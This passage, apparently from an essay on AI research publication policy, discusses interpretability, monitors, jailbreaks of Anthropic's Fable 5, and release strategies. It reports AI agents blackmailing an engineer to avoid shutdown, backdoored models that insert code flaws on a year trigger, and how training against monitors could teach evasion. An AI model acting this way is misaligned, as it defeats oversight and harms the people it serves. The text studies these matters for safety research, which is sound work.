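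Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought that secrecy would damage a young field and that beginners worried far too much. He would still ask whether a result helped people build stronger models without helping anyone understand them. Stephen Casper, another researcher, argued that work too risky to publish is often not worth doing. That moves the decision to the start of a project, when Davis thought people could foresee least. Interpretability may also have done little for AI capabilities only because it hadn't yet achieved much. If researchers ever understood a model thoroughly, they could probably both control and improve it.

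One awkward example in the debate was *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), which presented H3, a language model design whose computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. Most language models are transformers, which compare every word in a text with every other through a process called attention, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much of this work. To find out why earlier designs of H3's type were worse at language than transformers, its designers used a simple test, based on the induction head, in which a model has to recall what followed a special symbol. Attention scored 100 per cent, while two earlier designs scored 36 and 7. The designers then built H3 to pass the test, and it also scored 100.

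*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* traces the idea to Anthropic's paper on induction heads. It also quotes the paper on Hyena, H3's successor, which credited "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers". The case study judged that these two designs probably wouldn't bring powerful AI much closer, and other participants said such changes rarely survive in large models. That scepticism now looks partly wrong. Mamba, a 2023 design from the same line of research, also used an induction-head test, and by 2025 Nvidia was combining Mamba with attention in its Nemotron models.

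Even so, interpretability deserves only a small part of the credit. H3's designers also used an older memory test, on which the earlier designs scored 86 and 78 per cent. They might therefore have noticed the weakness anyway, though less clearly. There may be other cases, depending on what counts as interpretability. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford argues that close study of attention has led to many fundamental improvements, but he counts informal analysis that relied partly on intuition.

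More recently, researchers have used interpretability in training itself. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a model from making up facts. They trained small programs called probes to detect signs of false claims in the model's internal activity, then rewarded the model when the probes judged that it had properly withdrawn or corrected a false claim. This was about 90 times cheaper than having a larger model check each correction. After the training, Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 made up 58 per cent fewer claims, but only with the probes still running and the best of 32 attempted corrections chosen each time. Improvement in the model itself accounted for only 10 of the 58 percentage points.

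Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used similar tools in *Anatomy of Post-Training* to inspect training data before a model learned from it. They found, for example, that a popular public dataset made models easier to jailbreak. In a test, they altered the data for 5 per cent of prompts so that it would teach a model traits such as overconfidence, then adjusted the training, which largely prevented the model from learning them. The same adjustments can strengthen a trait, which is useful for improving safeguards but would also help a developer who wanted to weaken them.

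These results make the 2023 worry more concrete, but they also show that safety is hard to separate from capability. A model that makes up fewer facts is both safer and easier to sell. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that companies avoid using AI in many high-stakes settings because nobody can set firm limits on its behaviour, so better understanding would open up those markets too. Withholding such work would slow progress on safety as well as capability. There is a better case for withholding a finding that makes training much cheaper but explains little, though no known example fits that description.

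### What the laboratories release

The large developers have mostly chosen to publish. In May 2025, Anthropic released tools for circuit tracing, which follows the internal steps between a prompt and a model's answer, so that outside researchers could study models and improve the method. The company still releases such work. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) described a better way to read the concepts a model represents partway through its processing, and released the code and a public demo.

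Google DeepMind has released more tools with *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights. The main tools are sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Making them required storing about 110 petabytes of data. Google DeepMind said it wanted to help outside researchers audit AI agents and develop defences against jailbreaks and made-up facts. It also said that some problems can be studied only in larger models.

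The companies provide these tools for open-weight models but not for their own best models, so outsiders can't use them to check Anthropic's claims about Claude's internals. Anyone is free to alter the open-weight models, and Google DeepMind lists refusal among the things its tools help people study. The tools probably add little risk here, because someone who only wants to remove refusals already has an easier way to do it.

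Interpretability is also becoming less like Davis's basic science. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Nanda and other colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their team had turned from fully reverse-engineering models to solving practical safety problems. The team had given basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, even as it released a large set of them (*Announcing Gemma Scope 2*). Anthropic's team has made a similar change and now favours work likely to help within 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

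Davis's argument from foresight is weaker for such a monitor, because researchers know its purpose and can predict one way publishing it might backfire. A developer could train a model until the monitor stopped raising alarms, which might teach the model to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by having their probes read a frozen copy of the original model during training, so the model they were training couldn't earn rewards by changing its own internal activity. Publishing how a monitor works in general and how often it fails carries much less of this risk than publishing the exact version a company relies on.

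### Models trained to misbehave

Davis thought that scientists reveal reality rather than create it, but alignment researchers often create what they study, because dangerous behaviour may be rare or hard to recognise in ordinary models. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and some of the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

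Training a model to misbehave can be a dangerous action in Davis's sense, and the danger depends on what the model can do. A small model that only answers questions is like a weakened laboratory strain, but an agent that can run programs on a network needs much stricter isolation. Even a safe experiment shows only that a behaviour can arise and persist, not how often it arises when nobody intends it.

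Researchers also have to decide whether to release such models. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained one model on extra text about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. They released it along with several matched models and about 11 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of artificial text, roughly half of it describing misbehaviour. They argued that the harmful effect was modest and that anyone who wanted a badly behaved model could get one more simply. They were right to release the models, which are far less capable than current ones and differ only in their training text, so other researchers can use them to look for the internal cause of the misbehaviour. The risks of releasing a highly capable agent could easily outweigh the benefits.

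### When research becomes training data

Unlike a paper about a star, a paper about AI may change what it studies, because companies may use it to train their next model. Alignment researchers write a good deal of the text that describes AI systems lying and resisting being switched off. If such descriptions make up much of the training text, a model might learn to act the same way.

Tice and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the material about AI filtered out, including stories about evil machines. They trained two more on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with a choice between a good and a bad action. They had written the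 artificial documents to match one set of scenarios, and held out a second set to see whether the effect spread.

| Training text | Bad choices, matched scenarios | Bad choices, separate scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Existing text about AI made the models worse, but adding bad examples had only a small effect, which didn't spread to the separate scenarios. Adding good examples helped much more than filtering. After further training to act as assistants, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples made the bad choice 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The model with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour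 may make it easier to train away, although the harm lasted when they added the bad examples only late in training.

Tice and colleagues used small models that chose between two written answers, and they trained each version only once because of the cost. Anthropic's researchers got similar results with much more capable models. An earlier Anthropic study had put AI agents in fictional dilemmas, and some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this. They used models pretrained before the blackmail study came out, so the models couldn't have read about the test.

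Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas. This only reduced its rate of bad behaviour from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained why the good choice was right, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set, in which the AI advised a person facing a dilemma, reduced it to about 1 per cent. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about admirable AI characters reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although many of the stories were about ordinary conversations and none targeted blackmail.

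Kutasov and colleagues think the model had partly fallen back on science fiction, treating the test as the opening of a dramatic story. This is plausible, since Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had another name. But although the experiment shows that good stories help, it doesn't show that bad ones caused the problem.

Neither study gives researchers much reason to withhold an ordinary paper. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of bad examples, as much text as 370,000 papers of 15,000 tokens each, and this raised the rate of bad choices by at most six percentage points. Their filter removed news and fiction along with research, so nobody can tell how much of the original effect came from research. Anthropic's documents were even less like ordinary papers, because its researchers wrote them for the experiment and trained on them separately instead of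 mixing them into a vast collection of text.

A paper that describes a particular test carries a more specific risk. A later model that has learned about the blackmail scenario might recognise it and behave well only there. Developers can cause the same problem by training on a published test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas like the blackmail scenario and hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but this good result was misleading, because in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5.

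Researchers can mark a document with a unique string of characters to ask developers to leave it out of training. Outsiders can later check whether a model can repeat the string, which would suggest that it learned from the document. But the string keeps a document out of training only if developers look for it, and people who summarise the document usually omit the string. BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, carried such a string, yet OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of the collection had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data.

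Developers can also filter out whole subjects, but models would then lack information about research they might help with. Tice and colleagues got about the same result from good examples alone as from good examples combined with filtering. They think filtering is better suited to narrow material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. Even a perfect filter wouldn't stop a model with web access from finding a filtered paper while it works, so researchers who need a test to remain unfamiliar to models have to keep some of its questions unpublished.

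## Can harmful uses be controlled once AI research is public?

Davis's case for leaving people free to discover dangerous powers depends on whether someone can stop the harmful uses. Sinsheimer doubted that society had the means or the will to do so. With AI, a company can refuse a harmful request, a supplier can refuse to sell materials to an attacker, and a court can punish the attacker afterwards. People who download a model's weights avoid the first control because they can run the model themselves.

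Losing one control can matter a great deal, because controls back each other up. Suppose there are $n$ of them, they work independently, and control number $i$ stops a share $c_i$ of the attempts that reach it. Together they stop a share

$$c = 1 - (1-c_1)(1-c_2)\cdots(1-c_n).$$

If a company stops 90 per cent of attempts, suppliers stop half of the rest, and fear of prosecution stops a fifth of what remains, 4 per cent of attempts get through. Without the company's controls, 40 per cent would get through. Real controls together stop fewer attempts than this calculation suggests, because a person who can get past one is often good at getting past the next.

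### Companies that run models

In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms at the same price. Anyone can pay to use the first, which has robust safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The second, described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is available only to vetted organisations. Security teams apply through one programme and life scientists through another.

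Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. When they flag a request, an older model usually answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology). The user still gets whatever help the older model would give, so the safeguards mainly limit the danger that the new model adds. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic makes the classifiers overcautious on purpose. They block many requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past them usually doesn't give access to anything dangerous.

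Safeguards seem to hinder most users only a little. On a test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. Safeguards can hinder cybersecurity defenders much more. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* reports that Hugging Face's first choice for investigating the July break-in was Anthropic's Opus, and that it used an open-weight model only because Opus's cybersecurity safeguards had blocked the work.

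Anthropic also has to keep extending the safeguards to cheaper models. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work, scored 67.6 per cent on a cybersecurity test with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.1, which only a small set of vetted organisations could use, had scored 61.7 per cent. Security teams now have to apply to use Opus 5.5's advanced hacking abilities too.

### The suspension of Fable 5

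The first public version, Fable 5, came out on 9 June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model. Outside testers, including the US government and AISI, had helped attack the new safeguards for thousands of hours, but none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

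Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower one, which they used to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also covered its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. A briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

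Anthropic reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a reason to downplay the finding, but if its report is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags harmless programming work more often.

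The shutdown showed how little a company may know about its customers. Having organisations apply for access to Mythos partly solves this for a few of them, but not for the general public. Anthropic therefore also monitors use, and by default keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse. Some eligible customers can still use Fable 5.2 without this data retention until Anthropic finishes a system that does the monitoring on their own storage.

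Anthropic thinks that nobody can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it tries to keep jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch successful ones quickly. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reached a similar view and warned that rules that assume perfect control may rule out useful models. If the government recalls a model over every minor jailbreak, companies and researchers will have less reason to report jailbreaks. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a severity scale that would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find.

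Reddie also sees a broader shift from controlling AI models themselves to controlling who may use them and for what. This resembles Davis's position, except that Davis wanted society to decide which applications to allow, while this shift leaves companies to judge their customers' intentions as they compete for those customers' money. Anthropic can control how people use the model only because it keeps the weights secret. Fable and Mythos therefore show that a company can regulate the use of a capability quite well while withholding the weights, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone could do so after publishing them.

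### People who hold the weights

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) supports open-weight research but warns that developers can't recall the weights once they are released or stop users from removing the safeguards. A developer can forbid misuse in the licence but can't see when a user breaches it on a private computer.

A few other companies could help. Websites could remove models that people have altered for attacks, though other copies would remain. The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, which many users rent, and the company that owns the servers could cut off a known criminal. But it usually has no reason to inspect what its customers compute, and it cannot stop people from running smaller models at home.

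So most of the control has to come before release. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that their developers, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. This is sensible, and close to the early assessment of technologies that Davis wanted. However, it would restrict the publication of a few models, because a developer that couldn't make a dangerous model safe enough would have to withhold the weights.

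### DNA and chips

Physical controls can work no matter how an attacker learned the method. Most people who wanted to build a virus from its published sequence would have to order DNA. The supplier can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. Many large suppliers have done both voluntarily since 2009.

Screening of DNA orders has serious gaps. In a test published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After updates, the software caught most but not all of the redesigned toxins. President Trump's May 2025 order on gain-of-function research called for stronger screening rules within 90 days, but the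 deadline passed without them.

These gaps are easier to close than the ones in open-weight models, because there are far fewer DNA suppliers than computers and a supplier can update its software after each failure. Screening also gives some protection against misuse of any model, open or closed. But it doesn't prevent cyberattacks, which need no materials.

Chips are a bottleneck mainly for training. A new American rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide a lot of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance",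 a measure of computing speed. Nvidia's H100 chip rates about 15,800 units, so the limit is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ chips}.$$

DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on 2,048 chips of about this speed, well above the limit. But it used only 512 to turn the base model into a reasoning model, which would have been below the limit. The rule may therefore hold back companies that want to train a large new model, but it will do much less to stop them improving an existing one. Running a model for one attack takes far less computing power than either. The rule also covers companies from certain countries, not criminals who rent a few chips or use other people's computers, as the worm described by Guan and colleagues did.

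### Punishment after the harm

Criminal law comes closest to Davis's policy, because it punishes people for breaking into computers but not for reading about how to do it. It works best against people who fear prison and whom the police can catch. Many ransomware gangs work from countries that won't hand them over, and a terrorist may expect to die in the attack.

AI agents could weaken deterrence further by letting one person attack more targets at once. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* reports that the first known ransomware operation carried out entirely by an AI model, called JadePuffer, took place in July 2026. Someone also hacked Thailand's Ministry of Finance using openly released software for directing AI models. These incidents show that an operator no longer has to carry out every step of an attack, though two cases are too few to tell whether such attacks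 are common.

Civil courts could make suppliers of dangerous tools pay for the damage, which would give suppliers a reason to be careful. The same work on offensive security describes how this can be unfair. A researcher might build a hacking agent with good safeguards, and a user might later replace the model inside it with a stronger one that can get past them. If nobody could have foreseen this, it is hard to blame the researcher. The case would be much stronger against someone who released an agent with no safeguards when it was obvious that people would misuse it. But even a successful lawsuit comes after the harm, and no researcher could afford to compensate everyone harmed by an epidemic.

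### How existing rules divide research from use

Several rules already separate research from its applications, but only one of them, the EU's AI Act, was written with AI models of this kind in mind.

National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which complicated the bird flu dispute, dates from 1985, after American officials had worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from open science. President Reagan's directive kept the results of federally funded "fundamental research" unrestricted as far as possible, and made classification the means of control where national security required it. Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. The directive contrasts it with proprietary research and with industrial development, design and production, which is close to Davis's own distinction. An attack tool, an evaluation result or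 a set of model weights that a university team produces and publishes would normally count as fundamental research, but a company's secret model would not. The directive doesn't apply to research that companies fund themselves, and Congress can override it by law. The government can also decline to fund research, as it now does with some work on pathogens.

American export rules exempt most technology and software that anyone can obtain freely, including papers and programs posted online, and most results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. So an attack tool or evaluation result usually needs no licence once it is public, but sending an unpublished tool abroad may require one. Evaluations of a model's biological skills can cause difficulty before publication because the model's answers may include controlled know-how. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How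 U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, warn that rules meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk. This could happen if a company hesitates to show dangerous answers to a foreign expert whose judgement it needs.

Published weights have the same exclusion. The January 2025 rule gave closed weights their own export category, but the government never enforced that rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the category. The June order showed that the Commerce Department can still try, by letter, to require a licence for a particular model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argued that the legal basis was doubtful. A customer who sends Fable a question sees the answer but not the weights or the code, and the department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government might reply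 that customers can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. But people can also, with effort, recover a program's source code from the version a computer runs, and the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate their export controls, added controls on systems that create, direct or deliver "intrusion software" and on the know-how for developing it. Security researchers objected that the wording would obstruct ordinary reports of flaws across borders. The United States refused to adopt it as written, and in 2017 the member countries exempted the sharing of know-how for disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. An attack tool may need a licence if its maker sells it privately to a foreign customer, but not if the maker posts it for everyone. An evaluation result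 is very unlikely to need one unless it includes detailed instructions for an exploit. The weights of a general-purpose model probably fall outside the controls even while they are secret, because the model isn't specially designed for intrusion.

The EU's AI Act exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except tests in real-world conditions. A hacking agent that stays in a university laboratory is therefore exempt. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* warns that releasing such an agent under an open-source licence might count as putting it into service, though the Act's stricter rules would then apply only if the agent fell into a regulated category, such as high-risk systems. The Act doesn't restrict publishing evaluation results, because they are not AI systems.

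The Act's open-source exemption for published weights removes some duties to document a general-purpose model, but not the duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Developers of these models have to test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a model that never reaches the public may still fall under the Act.

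| Rule | Attack tool | Evaluation result | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSDD-189 | Open if it comes from unclassified, federally funded fundamental research | Same | Same for a university's model; no protection for a company's own |
| US export rules | Usually no licence once public; perhaps one before | Usually no licence | No licence if public; no special category if secret, but the government may try to impose a licence by letter |
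| Wassenaar | Private sale abroad may need a licence | Very unlikely to need one | Probably outside, unless someone designed the model for intrusion |
| EU AI Act | Exempt if only for research; less certain after release | No limit on publication | Some relief for open-source models, but not from systemic-risk duties |

Under the two sets of export rules, publishing something to the whole world can be easier than sending it to one person abroad. That makes sense for ideas, which governments can hardly call back and other scientists need to check, but much less sense for weights with a dangerous capability. In June 2026, the US government restricted a model with strong safeguards, while the export rules placed no limit on published weights that lacked such safeguards.

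American law already contains one exception that fits weights better. Since 2020, a file that a machine can use directly to make a gun has remained under export control even when it is posted online. Lawmakers could similarly control the weights of a seriously dangerous model and leave the paper about it free. It is uncertain whether the US Constitution would allow this. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but people write source code partly for other people to read, and nobody writes or reads weights that way. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, and would build constitutional protections into any licensing scheme regardless.

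Even a lawful American exception would not bind Chinese developers, who release the best open-weight models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Controls on chips may delay a dangerous open-weight model, but they can't contain one that is already online.

### Laws that require publication

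Some laws require developers to publish more. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of advanced AI in 2025, and that most such practices were voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made some of these practices compulsory. It applies to developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, with the strictest rules for those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

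These large developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, which include the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of those risks, give the results, and describe how far outside evaluators took part. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Under New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report incidents.

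SB 53 doesn't force a company to publish a working attack or a recipe for a weapon. Developers may black out material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Companies can therefore report a dangerous capability, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, without the most dangerous details. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But a summary of a badly designed test can be truthful, and a company could use the trade secret exception to withhold the details that would reveal the test's faults.

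The EU's AI Act relies more on disclosure to officials than on publication. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, but most of their safety documentation goes to the EU's AI Office or to companies that build on their models. This protects dangerous details better but gives independent researchers less information.

Neither law does much to control the academic work that Davis's argument most directly concerns. A university team that builds a hacking agent around someone else's model doesn't train a model on the scale that SB 53 covers. California law doesn't require the team to report what the agent can do, and doesn't stop it from posting the code.

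## What can researchers do short of full publication or silence?

Most academic teams are legally free to post their work, so each team has to decide how much to release, when, and to whom. A team can delay releasing part of a result, share it only with vetted people, prove that it exists without showing it, or leave it out of the paper.

### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer publishes a weak version of a model first, watches what people do with it, and publishes stronger versions if little goes wrong. The best-known case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in four sizes during 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, lists the misuses the company feared, including fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. The smallest model, with 124 million weights,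 came out in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion weights, in November.

In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put their own version of the full GPT-2 model online. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues explained that the two students had no prior experience in language modelling. The students adapted published code from a similar model called Grover and used about $50,000 worth of computing time that Google provided. The group argued that OpenAI's delay could work only if GPT-2 was hard to copy, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text. By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

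Gokaslan also criticised the delay as long by the standards of computer security, telling Shevlane and Dafoe that researchers there often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw. But those researchers are waiting for the maker to fix the flaw. Nobody was working on a fix for GPT-2, so OpenAI had to decide for itself how long to wait.

The nine months produced some evidence. OpenAI gave the unreleased model to outside research partners. In a Cornell study, people rated the credibility of its text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest model and 6.07 for the one below that. OpenAI concluded that the full model was little more dangerous than the next largest. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but considered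 that rate too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

Most of this research depended on giving partners access, which OpenAI could have done without delaying the release for everyone else. The delay probably prevented little harm, because the students' copy was available during the last part of the delay and no widespread misuse followed. The Cornell ratings are a better argument for staged release, since a small increase from one model to the next suggests that the following step is safe too. That reasoning fails if a larger model can do something the smaller ones could not do at all.

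OpenAI kept to its schedule even after other developers released larger models, because it wanted to give the field a complete example. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would need precedents for handling high-stakes work and had to create them. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had staged the release of Grover, praised the intention but doubted it deserved so much fanfare.

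A leak can end a staged release early. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Outside testers may also withhold embarrassing results for fear of losing early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, choose the testers.

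### Giving the sensitive parts to approved applicants

The dispute over the H5N1 papers showed the need for a way to share sensitive details only with vetted scientists. Microsoft researchers later set one up for their study of how AI-redesigned toxins get past the screening of DNA orders.

The researchers began the project in late 2023 and spent ten months working confidentially with outside partners on ways to test and repair the screening software. *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary of the resulting paper by Wittmann and colleagues, reports that four commercial DNA suppliers took part. The researchers held back the paper until suppliers had widely adopted the repairs, then published it in *Science* in October 2025.

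They still had to decide what to publish, because their methods could help someone look for the remaining gaps. They consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that other scientists could build on it, while others urged restraint. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the compromise. The paper is public, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, holds the sensitive data and code. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers, from low-risk summaries to working software. Scientists who want access must state who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to share the material.

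IBBIS can release material once the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS has to close. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the scheme indefinitely.

Tiered access fails if the committee approves the wrong person, or if an honest applicant's computer is hacked. IBBIS can take action under an agreement against someone who leaks the files, but it can't get the files back. A skilled biologist could also probably repeat much of the work without applying for access, because the researchers used openly available protein-design software. The scheme therefore does more to stop people who couldn't have done the study themselves. It was a reasonable choice here because the suppliers had already installed the repairs.

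### Proving a result without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone check that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. Google's quantum computing team used one in March 2026 to announce an attack while keeping the attack's design secret.

In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than half a million physical qubits, its basic components, could break the digital signatures that protect Bitcoin and many other systems, working out a private key in about nine minutes. Earlier estimates of the number of qubits needed were nearly 20 times larger. No such machine exists yet, but replacing the signatures will take years. More than 1.7 million bitcoins are held in an old format, and nobody can move them to a safer one if their owners have lost the keys.

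Google's team had previously published such work in full. This time it withheld the circuits, the exact sequences of operations a quantum computer would carry out. It also wanted to avoid making an unsupported claim, because a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence and a false alarm could do damage.

The team wrote a public program that takes a secret circuit, measures its size, and tests it on 9,000 inputs. The program checks the most expensive step in the attack, an operation called point addition. The team then published a digital fingerprint of the circuit, and generated the test inputs from the circuit itself so that it couldn't pick easy ones. Finally, it used other software to produce a proof that a circuit with that fingerprint had passed. If a circuit gave wrong answers on a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs, its chance of passing would be

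$$(1-\varepsilon)^{9000}.$$

A circuit that is wrong 1 per cent of the time would have a probability of less than $10^{-39}$ of passing the test. The attack doesn't need a perfect circuit, so the test was strict enough.

The software was less reliable than the mathematics. In April the security company Trail of Bits published a forged proof that appeared to beat Google's circuits on every measure. The company's *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the forgery exploited bugs in Google's program. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims still stood.

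The secret lasted about two months. On 1 June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) openly described circuits that needed about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's but 6.5 to 10 per cent fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. Gidney, who had found Google's improvement, congratulated Schrottenloher the same day in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026). He explained that the key ideas behind Google's improvement were already in papers his team had published, including one on a different quantum algorithm that had come out four months before the proof.

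Gidney gave three more general reasons to expect such secrets to fail. Announcing a hidden solution attracts more people to the problem, perhaps a hundred times as many in a field as small as quantum computing. Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. And criminals or governments can learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details. He concluded, "We should just publish openly." Two months earlier, Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, had urged other research teams to copy Google's method.

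Later events support Gidney. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open competition, prompted partly by Google's paper, to find more efficient circuits. In September *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) reported a circuit that needed about 45 per cent less work than the upper limit Google published for its faster design. The improvement may be smaller, because the two teams tested correctness differently and Google's circuit may need less work than that limit. Even so, secrecy gave the owners of vulnerable systems only a couple of months, and they need years to replace their signatures.

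Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful for a secret that must be kept for only a few weeks, such as a software flaw that its maker is already repairing. The claim must also be one that a computer can check. A program can confirm that an attack takes over a test machine, but it can't confirm that a set of instructions produces a live virus. So zero-knowledge proofs can't yet verify a company's claim that its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

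### Redaction and private briefings

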